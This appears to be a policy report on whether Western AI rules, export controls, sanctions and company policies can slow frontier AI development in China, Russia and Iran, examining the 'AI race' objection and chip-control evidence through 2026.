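# Can Western Domestic Governance Constrain AI Development in China, Russia and Iran?

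## The objection and its premises

Domestic governance of artificial intelligence means the rules a state makes for people and firms under its authority, and the policies its companies adopt for themselves. A recurring objection to such rules in the West (the United States, Europe and their allies) is that China, Russia and Iran will ignore them and gain from any delay they cause in Western AI development.

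Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, stated the objection in one sentence at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He said AI companies cannot slow down because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". But Observer reported that he was arguing against selling advanced AI chips to China, and that he thought Washington's recent easing of chip restrictions left less time to understand the technology and its dangers. On this view, a government can slow a rival's progress, which gives domestic companies more time to develop AI carefully.

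President Donald Trump used the objection on 8 November 2026, in a televised interview with the columnist Ross Douthat (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, Trump answered that the risks were manageable. He said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he also said America is "leading number one" and China has no guardrails at all. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that two months earlier he had acknowledged a need for some regulation, without giving specifics, and had blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces".

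Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Douthat disputed the claim about China, replying that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump answered that whatever President Xi says is law there. That answer is hard to reconcile with the objection, because if Xi's word is law, China can restrain its developers, though it is unclear whether it wants to.

Amodei and Trump agree about the rival but not about how dangerous AI is. Amodei wants more time because he takes the danger seriously, and by September he was leading a call for the industry to "pace the frontier". When Douthat mentioned that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent, Trump said the risk was less real than people claim.

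### Frontier AI and the rules on it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by using enormous quantities of text, code and other data to adjust its parameters, which are many billions of numbers. Training the model and running it for customers both require compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Governments that want to slow a rival tend to start with chips, because only a few firms can make the best ones, while ideas and software cross borders easily.

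OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build frontier models in the United States. In China, the developers closest to them include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and flotation, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. No Russian or Iranian company is comparable to either group. Trump told Douthat that the contest is only between America and China.

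Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy for their frontier models, which they write themselves and can change. The policies follow much the same procedure. The company names capabilities that would be dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. When a model reaches a threshold, the policy calls for safeguards, such as tighter security around the parameters or filters on what the model will answer.

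Laws have begun to require some of these practices. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and not punish whistleblowers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027. None of the three laws caps how capable a model may become or requires a licence to train one.

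### The five premises

Written out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Western rules bind only those under Western jurisdiction.
2. China, Russia and Iran will accept no limits of their own.
3. The rules therefore cost the West its lead, meaning the number of months by which its best models reached a given level before the rival's did.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the harms the rules prevent.
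5. No enforceable agreement can make restraint mutual.

Therefore the West should not adopt the rules.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Premises 3 and 4 weigh the lead a rule would sacrifice against the harm it would prevent. The objection gives no reason to reject a rule that doesn't reduce the West's lead, and even one that does may be worth having if it prevents something worse. The other three premises each rule out a way the rival might slow down too, whether because Western rules reach it, because its own government restrains it, or because the governments strike a bargain. A critic has to refute only one premise, but must show that it is wrong by enough to weaken the objection. If Chinese regulation slowed Chinese developers by a week a year, premise 2 would be false and the objection would be about as strong as before.

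In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) criticizes a closely related argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarizes as "win first, tidy up later". He rejects its three assumptions: that a lead won by deregulating will last, that safety rules severely slow innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure on balance. All three fall under premises 3 and 4, because Abiri takes the race as given and asks only whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise. His point about durability matters especially for premise 4, because a lead that can be locked in and then used to set terms for everyone else is worth far more than one that disappears within a year.

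Abiri also says that both sides can use this reasoning by swapping "China" and "the USA". An official in Beijing who accepts it will resist Chinese rules for fear of American developers, and officials in Washington will then treat his resistance as evidence for premise 2.

Premise 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2. If true, they establish only that the rival is free of the rule, not that the rule slows anyone down. How much a rule slows the leader depends heavily on the kind of rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is six months ahead and that both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. If the leader halts, the rival catches up in six months. If a rule makes the leader 5 per cent slower, the gap closes by a twentieth of a month each month, and the rival needs ten years. (In general, a slowdown of fraction *s* uses up a lead of *L* months in *L*/*s* months.) A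 real follower might move faster, since it can copy what the leader has already worked out, but the contrast between the two cases would remain.

A duty to report incidents is at the far end of that scale. It takes engineers and lawyers some hours after something has gone wrong, and it is hard to see how that could shorten the lead by a month. Tests before release fall in between because they may delay a product by some weeks while the developer continues work on the next model. The objection therefore applies well to a halt in development but hardly at all to a reporting duty, which the statutes now in force resemble much more closely.

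Defenders of the objection reply that small burdens add up. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has warned that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. Fifty slightly different reporting duties could cost more than one. But that is an argument for a single national law, so someone can accept it and still support regulation.

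### What "constrain" can mean

Premise 1 is nearly a truism only if "constrain" means "bind in law". A Californian regulator, for example, cannot fine a laboratory in Hangzhou that does no business in California. But a government can also constrain a foreign developer in four other ways, none of which requires authority over the developer.

- It can bind the developer in law, with a duty that a court or regulator enforces.
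- It can deny inputs, by forbidding its own firms to supply chips, tools or models.
- It can deter, by making a credible threat to respond if the other state goes too far.
- It can influence by example, when other governments copy a rule or their own reformers cite it.
- It can exchange limits, keeping a restriction on condition that the rival keeps one too.

Premise 1 may be true of binding in law but false of everything else on the list. For example, export controls, which require a licence before listed goods go to certain countries, are domestic law. They bind the American seller, but they also cause a shortage for a Chinese buyer who is not bound by American law. Amodei's argument at Davos that chip sales shorten the time available for caution depends on this effect, because it assumes that refusing to sell would lengthen that time.

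Deterrence needs no jurisdiction, but it works only if the other government believes the threat, values what it could lose, and expects the threatening state to notice the conduct it wants to prevent in time. Influence by example is the weakest of these means and the hardest to measure, because a government that adopts a rule resembling a foreign one may have had its own reasons for doing so.

The exchange of limits involves premise 5. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared the Davos panel with Amodei, said that AI would have to develop more slowly for its arrival in society to go well, and that slowing it "would require some coordination". He called cooperation on safety standards between countries such as the United States and China "vitally needed". Both men saw the same obstacle to slowing down alone. Hassabis treated it as a reason to negotiate, which makes sense only if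 premise 5 is false or might become false.

Domestic rules have a part in any such negotiation. A government cannot credibly promise another government that its developers will stop at an agreed limit if it has no legal power over them and no means of knowing what they are training. Some domestic rules, especially reporting duties, are therefore closer to prerequisites for bargaining than to the advance concessions described in the objection.

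### The objection in company policy

Anthropic has written a version of the objection into its own rules. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that promise. Anthropic will not commit to pausing where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company has thus replaced unilateral restraint, a limit that one side adopts whatever its rivals do, with restraint that depends on how far behind its rivals are.

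The logic is the same as in premises 3 and 5, with companies in place of countries. If one developer stops and the others go on, the one that stopped loses its position and another developer builds the dangerous model anyway. But Anthropic's competitor may well be another American company, and there the analogy fails, because Congress can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the same time. A common rule would remove the pressure these companies put on one another, whatever China did. A company's reason for not pausing alone is therefore an argument for domestic regulation when its competitors are American, and it supports the objection only when they are foreign.

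The change is weak evidence that the premises are true. It does show that the reasoning has practical effects, since it influenced a company that had built much of its reputation on caution.

### The political history of the argument

American companies were using the argument well before there were any frontier AI laws to oppose. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, also reports that one official later concluded Altman's claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate about the Cambridge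 Analytica data scandal, warned that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

The argument reached frontier AI legislation in 2024. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website with the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every request, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. That August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI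 superiority".

Politicians also made this argument. Abiri recounts that supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws told Congress that America would otherwise lose the race to China. Congress rejected the moratorium. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asks his adviser David Sacks to draft a single federal law to replace them.

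This history proves that firms had a motive for making their claims, but whether the claims are true has to be checked against evidence. Motive matters most where a claim rests on the speaker's word, as Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project did. It matters much less for the five premises, which anyone can test against court rulings, chip shipments, model evaluations and treaties. Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and funded two of the research bodies whose ideas shaped the Biden administration's chip controls.

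The idea of an AI race determines little policy by itself, since people who agree that there is a race have drawn opposite conclusions about advanced chips, the most important input in the field. The Biden administration cited the race as its reason to keep those chips from China. Nvidia, which sells them, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own.

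The rhetoric could itself affect whether the premises are true. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told her that the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but if it is typical, American talk of a race has been making premise 2 a little truer.

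## How Western law reaches beyond Western territory

Premise 1, that Western rules bind only those under Western jurisdiction, depends on how far jurisdiction extends. International law separates the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but it left states wide freedom to make laws about people, property and acts abroad. The United States can therefore prohibit an activity in Shenzhen even though it may not send officials there to stop it. Most of the instruments below avoid this problem by placing the duty on someone the government can punish, usually a supplier.

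### Four grounds for jurisdiction

- Territory. A Chinese company that trains a model in a Virginia data centre must obey American law there.
- Nationality. The American chip controls of October 2022 restricted the "activities" of US persons, as Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) records. An American engineer helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could need a licence to go on working.
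- Origin of goods. An advanced Nvidia chip stays subject to American export law after its sale, so a buyer in Dubai needs permission from Washington to resell it to China.
- Access to a market. The EU AI Act covers a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe, even if the company has no office there.

### Licences, lists and foreign-made goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. An exporter checks how BIS classifies the item, where it is going and who will use it, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. For the best AI chips, BIS applies its strictest rules to Country Group D:5, a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran.

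A licence requirement can still allow sales. The Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case, though Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has stopped those sales.

The Entity List adds controls on named foreign organisations. Anyone sending goods covered by the American rules to an organisation on the list needs a licence, wherever the sender is. BIS listed Zhipu AI in January 2025, though the listing does not forbid Zhipu to train models. The list remains in force, but BIS added no names between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global (2026).

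The foreign direct product rule extends American control to goods that have never been in the United States. It covers specified foreign-made items if the maker used certain American technology or software, or made them in a plant that depends on equipment derived from it. Nearly all advanced chip factories depend on such equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two more versions of the rule in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes them as aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, because Huawei had probably had them made with American technology and without a licence. In theory, American restrictions can therefore apply to the use of a Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre.

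If a company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, and the company may need a licence. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from this requirement because it feared the effect on American business.

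### Dutch and Japanese machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) credits the first Trump administration with pressing for that restriction. Since 2023, the Netherlands has also required export licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation, and Japan has required them for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. Both countries' controls apply to goods leaving their own territory.

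The United States could claim authority over many of these machines through its foreign direct product rule, but in 2024 it exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would make that exemption temporary. American officials would first negotiate with allies, and the administration would then impose its own controls abroad. Eastland reports that the sponsors have softened one part, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of banning the work outright.

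### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could apparently rent time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that a cloud provider exports nothing when a customer uses its machines, because the provider transfers no goods, software or technology.

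Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Frontier developers use hundreds of thousands of chips.

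The duty continues after the chips are delivered. If a Malaysian operator later starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its approval. Operators who already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier therefore cannot safely avoid asking who the customers are. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

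The legal basis for US restrictions on remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new powers to regulate remote access services. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS maintains that rules from 2023 already prohibited much of this trade.

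### Payments and investment

Financial sanctions act on payments. When the US Treasury blocks a foreign company, Americans may not deal with it and must freeze any of its property they hold. Most international dollar payments pass through American banks, so foreign banks tend to avoid blocked companies too. Secondary sanctions go further by threatening to close a foreign bank's American accounts over business that is legal where the bank operates. The United States uses both kinds against Russia and Iran, but has dealt with Chinese AI developers mainly through export controls. EU sanctions have a narrower legal reach, since they apply to people and companies from the EU and to business done there.

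A US Treasury rule in force since January 2025 also bars Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations or meant solely for military use. Americans must also report some investments in companies developing less powerful systems. The rule doesn't prevent foreign investors, such as a Saudi fund, from making the same investments. In December 2025 Congress wrote the restrictions into statute and extended them to other countries, including Russia and Iran, but gave the Treasury until early 2027 to write the new regulations.

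### The chip bills in Congress

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Match Act and two other bills to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. None of the three was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Trump already opposes Blackwell sales, but he could reverse a policy more easily than a statute.

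The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad carry some means of detecting diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that in March a House committee voted 42–0 for a version that does not make location tracking compulsory. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes text that would let periodic audits at the buyer's site satisfy the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips.

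The industry's trade association had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies abroad to run software that tracks where its processors are. A separate bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines (Mangalorean, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

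### One chip from California to China

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it and a data centre in Malaysia buys it.

| Step | Whose law applies | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers design the chip in California | American law, by territory. It also covers sending the design to Taiwan. | It does not cover a rival chip that foreign engineers design and make without controlled American technology. |
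| A factory in Taiwan makes the chip | Taiwanese law, by territory, and American law, through the foreign direct product rule. | American officials need Taiwan's consent to inspect the factory. |
| The factory prints the circuits with an ASML machine | Dutch law governed the machine's export to Taiwan. | Dutch law makes no claim on the chips. |
| A Malaysian data centre buys the chip | Malaysian law, by territory, and American law, by origin. Since November the seller needs a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American group and the seller reports the sale. | BIS depends on what the seller and buyer disclose. |
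| The data centre rents computing time to a Chinese company | American law, if the capacity exceeds the threshold. | Smaller rentals and recommender systems fall outside the new data-centre control. |
| A dealer takes the chip to Shenzhen without a licence | American law still forbids the transfer. | American officials may be able to prosecute the dealer, but they cannot seize the chip in China. |

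Premise 1 is therefore wrong about this chip for almost its entire journey to China. Once the chip is there, the American rule still formally applies, but enforcing it depends on finding someone outside China to punish.

A Chinese designer might try to avoid most of these steps by ordering chips from Taiwan through a front company. BIS therefore requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removed two ways of overcoming that presumption for designers from China and certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also affects some friendly countries, such as Israel, whose designers need individual approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

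### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, a model available only to selected customers, but had stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models online.

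Officials feared that hostile users could get round the model's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it, and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could do the same. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, would not confirm this to Congress and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation. According to S&P Global, he also admitted that other departments had not reviewed the order.

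The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. BIS often sends such letters about sales of chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identifies two novel claims in the letter. BIS treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to software is not one. It also relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

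Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 organisations. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

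The episode shows that the American government can make an American company withdraw a model worldwide in an evening. It also gave the government a way to use export law to press companies on domestic safety policy. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show the government new models before release. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored that voluntary scheme.

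But this power works only if the company keeps the model on computers it controls. If Anthropic had published Fable's parameters, Washington could not have recalled the copies by sending a letter. Customers may also look for suppliers whose services Washington cannot cut off. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

BIS has not replaced the letter with a general rule on models. Its November rule deleted the Biden administration's control on exporting model parameters, which the government had never enforced.

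### Company bans

A company can also refuse foreign customers without a government order. Anthropic already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in restricted regions. A Chinese group's Singaporean subsidiary is therefore barred despite its local address. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that no other frontier developer had gone so far.

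Anthropic's ban works through its terms of service, so it needs no jurisdiction over the customer. It depends on Anthropic knowing who owns the customer, and it does not stop competitors from serving the customers Anthropic rejects. The ban was already in force when Commerce sent its June letter, so the letter newly shut out largely Canadians, Germans and others whom the United States had little reason to fear. McGuire complained that Canadians had lost access to the models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China.

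### The EU AI Act and Chinese providers

The EU's AI Act reaches foreign developers mainly through their access to the European market. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the provider is based, and to some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. A developer in Hangzhou that sells its model in Europe must document it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. If it trained the model with more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and imposes the duties on risk, incidents and security described earlier. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

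Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a model provider, order it to withdraw a model from the market and, from August 2026, fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, so exclusion from the market is the more credible threat, but it matters only to a company that values European customers. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, argues that Europe has limited control over AI because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models.

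The Act does not cover a model that a Chinese company offers only in China and whose output nobody uses in the EU. It also excludes any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is the People's Liberation Army or a European army. The Act therefore cannot restrain the Chinese military uses of AI that most worry supporters of the objection.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. The Act applies whether or not a provider signs, but there is little public evidence of whether Chinese providers meet its requirements.

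A dispute under European data protection law suggests how hard it may be to make foreign AI companies comply. When Italy's regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores that week, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's parameters.

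## What chip and model controls have done to AI development in China

American law applies to chips for most of their route to China, but that alone does not make Chinese AI worse. Denial, which means slowing another state's programme by withholding something it needs, works only if Chinese developers end up with less compute than they would otherwise have had and the shortage holds their models back. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if Nvidia had kept selling its best chips there freely, but researchers can count chips and measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. The chip counts point to a severe shortage, yet the models trail by less than one would expect from such a shortage. Much of the argument about chip controls is about that mismatch.

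### Four years of chip controls

- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia goes on to design weaker chips, such as the H20, that stay within the limits.
- April 2025: The Trump administration halts H20 exports without warning. By October it has approved limited sales again, but Chinese regulators have barred companies from buying.
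- December 2025: After meeting Xi, Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers.
- January 2026: BIS starts to review H200 applications case by case. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what goes to American customers, and the chips pass through the United States, which charges a 25 per cent tariff.
- July 2026: Kessler, the head of BIS, tells Congress that there have been "minimal exports" of the H200 so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).
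- August 2026: Beijing approves its first H200 imports, for ByteDance and Tencent.
- November 2026: BIS restricts the renting of chips abroad. The next day Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales but was out of office when the company announced the halt. He returned on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), so the halt may not last. Trump has also suggested Nvidia could sell China its stronger Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

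By then Beijing had become a bigger obstacle to H200 sales than Washington. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the whole H200 generation in the quarter to 25 October. That comes to $4,000 for each chip in Hong Kong, far less than an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not booked most of them as sales that quarter or one of the figures is wrong.

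Chinese commentators disagree about whether to buy American chips. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes some who fear falling behind without the chips and others who fear becoming dependent on them. The sceptics point to April 2025, when companies that had built on the H20 suddenly lost their supply. Beijing's import licences suggest a compromise. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's US allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Beijing would have little reason to set that condition if it thought the chips useless, so it probably wants its companies to have the computing power while Huawei keeps the domestic market.

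### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of national compute usually convert different chips into a common unit, such as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports the best-known estimates, from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. They give the United States about 70 per cent of world AI compute and China 15 per cent, a ratio of roughly 5 to 1. Tao also cites the research organisation RAND, which estimated that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as large as 10 to 1.

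The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Counting by location is a weakness here, because a chip in Virginia counts as American even when a Chinese company is renting it.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* avoids this by adding up the chips that China bought legally, those smuggled in, those that Chinese companies made, and those they rent abroad. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of it comes from domestic chips and overseas rental. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch's data to put worldwide sales since 2022 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which the main American cloud companies account for 16 million. China's total is therefore equal to about 14 per cent of worldwide sales, with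 a range of 9 to 24 per cent. This is close to Epoch's 15 per cent partly by luck, since the two estimates count different things at different dates.

China's own published figure is lower, at 788 exaflops of national capacity in June 2025, according to data released at a Chinese industry conference and reported by Tao. That is about the peak output of 800,000 H100s. The figure presumably excludes chips abroad and smuggled chips that their owners don't want to declare.

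### What Chinese factories can make

An AI chip needs a processor to do the arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data as fast as the processor can use it. China has trouble making either. Its factories can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they use older ones that must expose the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

The most detailed public comparison is *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that opposes the sales. IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processors in 2025. It then adjusted for yield, the share of chips that work. Reported yields for Huawei's Ascend chips ranged from 5 to 20 per cent, against a likely 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's Blackwell. With yields of 12.5 per cent for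 China and 60 per cent for the United States, the advantage grows almost fivefold, to between 170 and 180 times China's capacity.

Memory is scarcer still. IFP expected China to make enough HBM in 2026 for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which it counts as equivalent to 55,000 B300s, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. The industry analysts' forecasts that IFP collected put Huawei's 2026 output at between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents. To reach even the lowest forecast, Huawei would need stockpiled or smuggled Korean memory. Engineers who took Huawei's AI chips apart found processors made in Taiwan and memory made in Korea, both of which Huawei had stockpiled before Washington tightened its rules.

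IFP expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei to produce 1 or 2 per cent as many. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a different analysis, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, which put Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Both are forecasts, and IFP's rests largely on models of factory capacity. Huawei's own target for 2025 was of roughly similar size. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, it was reportedly aiming for 400,000 Ascend 910 chips, which would be at most 80,000 B300-equivalents at IFP's conversion rate. Epoch adds that Huawei divides its chips among many developers and that defects make them hard to use in very large training runs.

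### Smuggled and rented chips

Researchers have to study chip smuggling through the cases that come to light. American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips towards China. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth in about three months of 2025. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI uses such evidence in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs and reports the spread of results. This accounts for uncertainty in the known cases, but Epoch AI still has to assume how many cases nobody has found.

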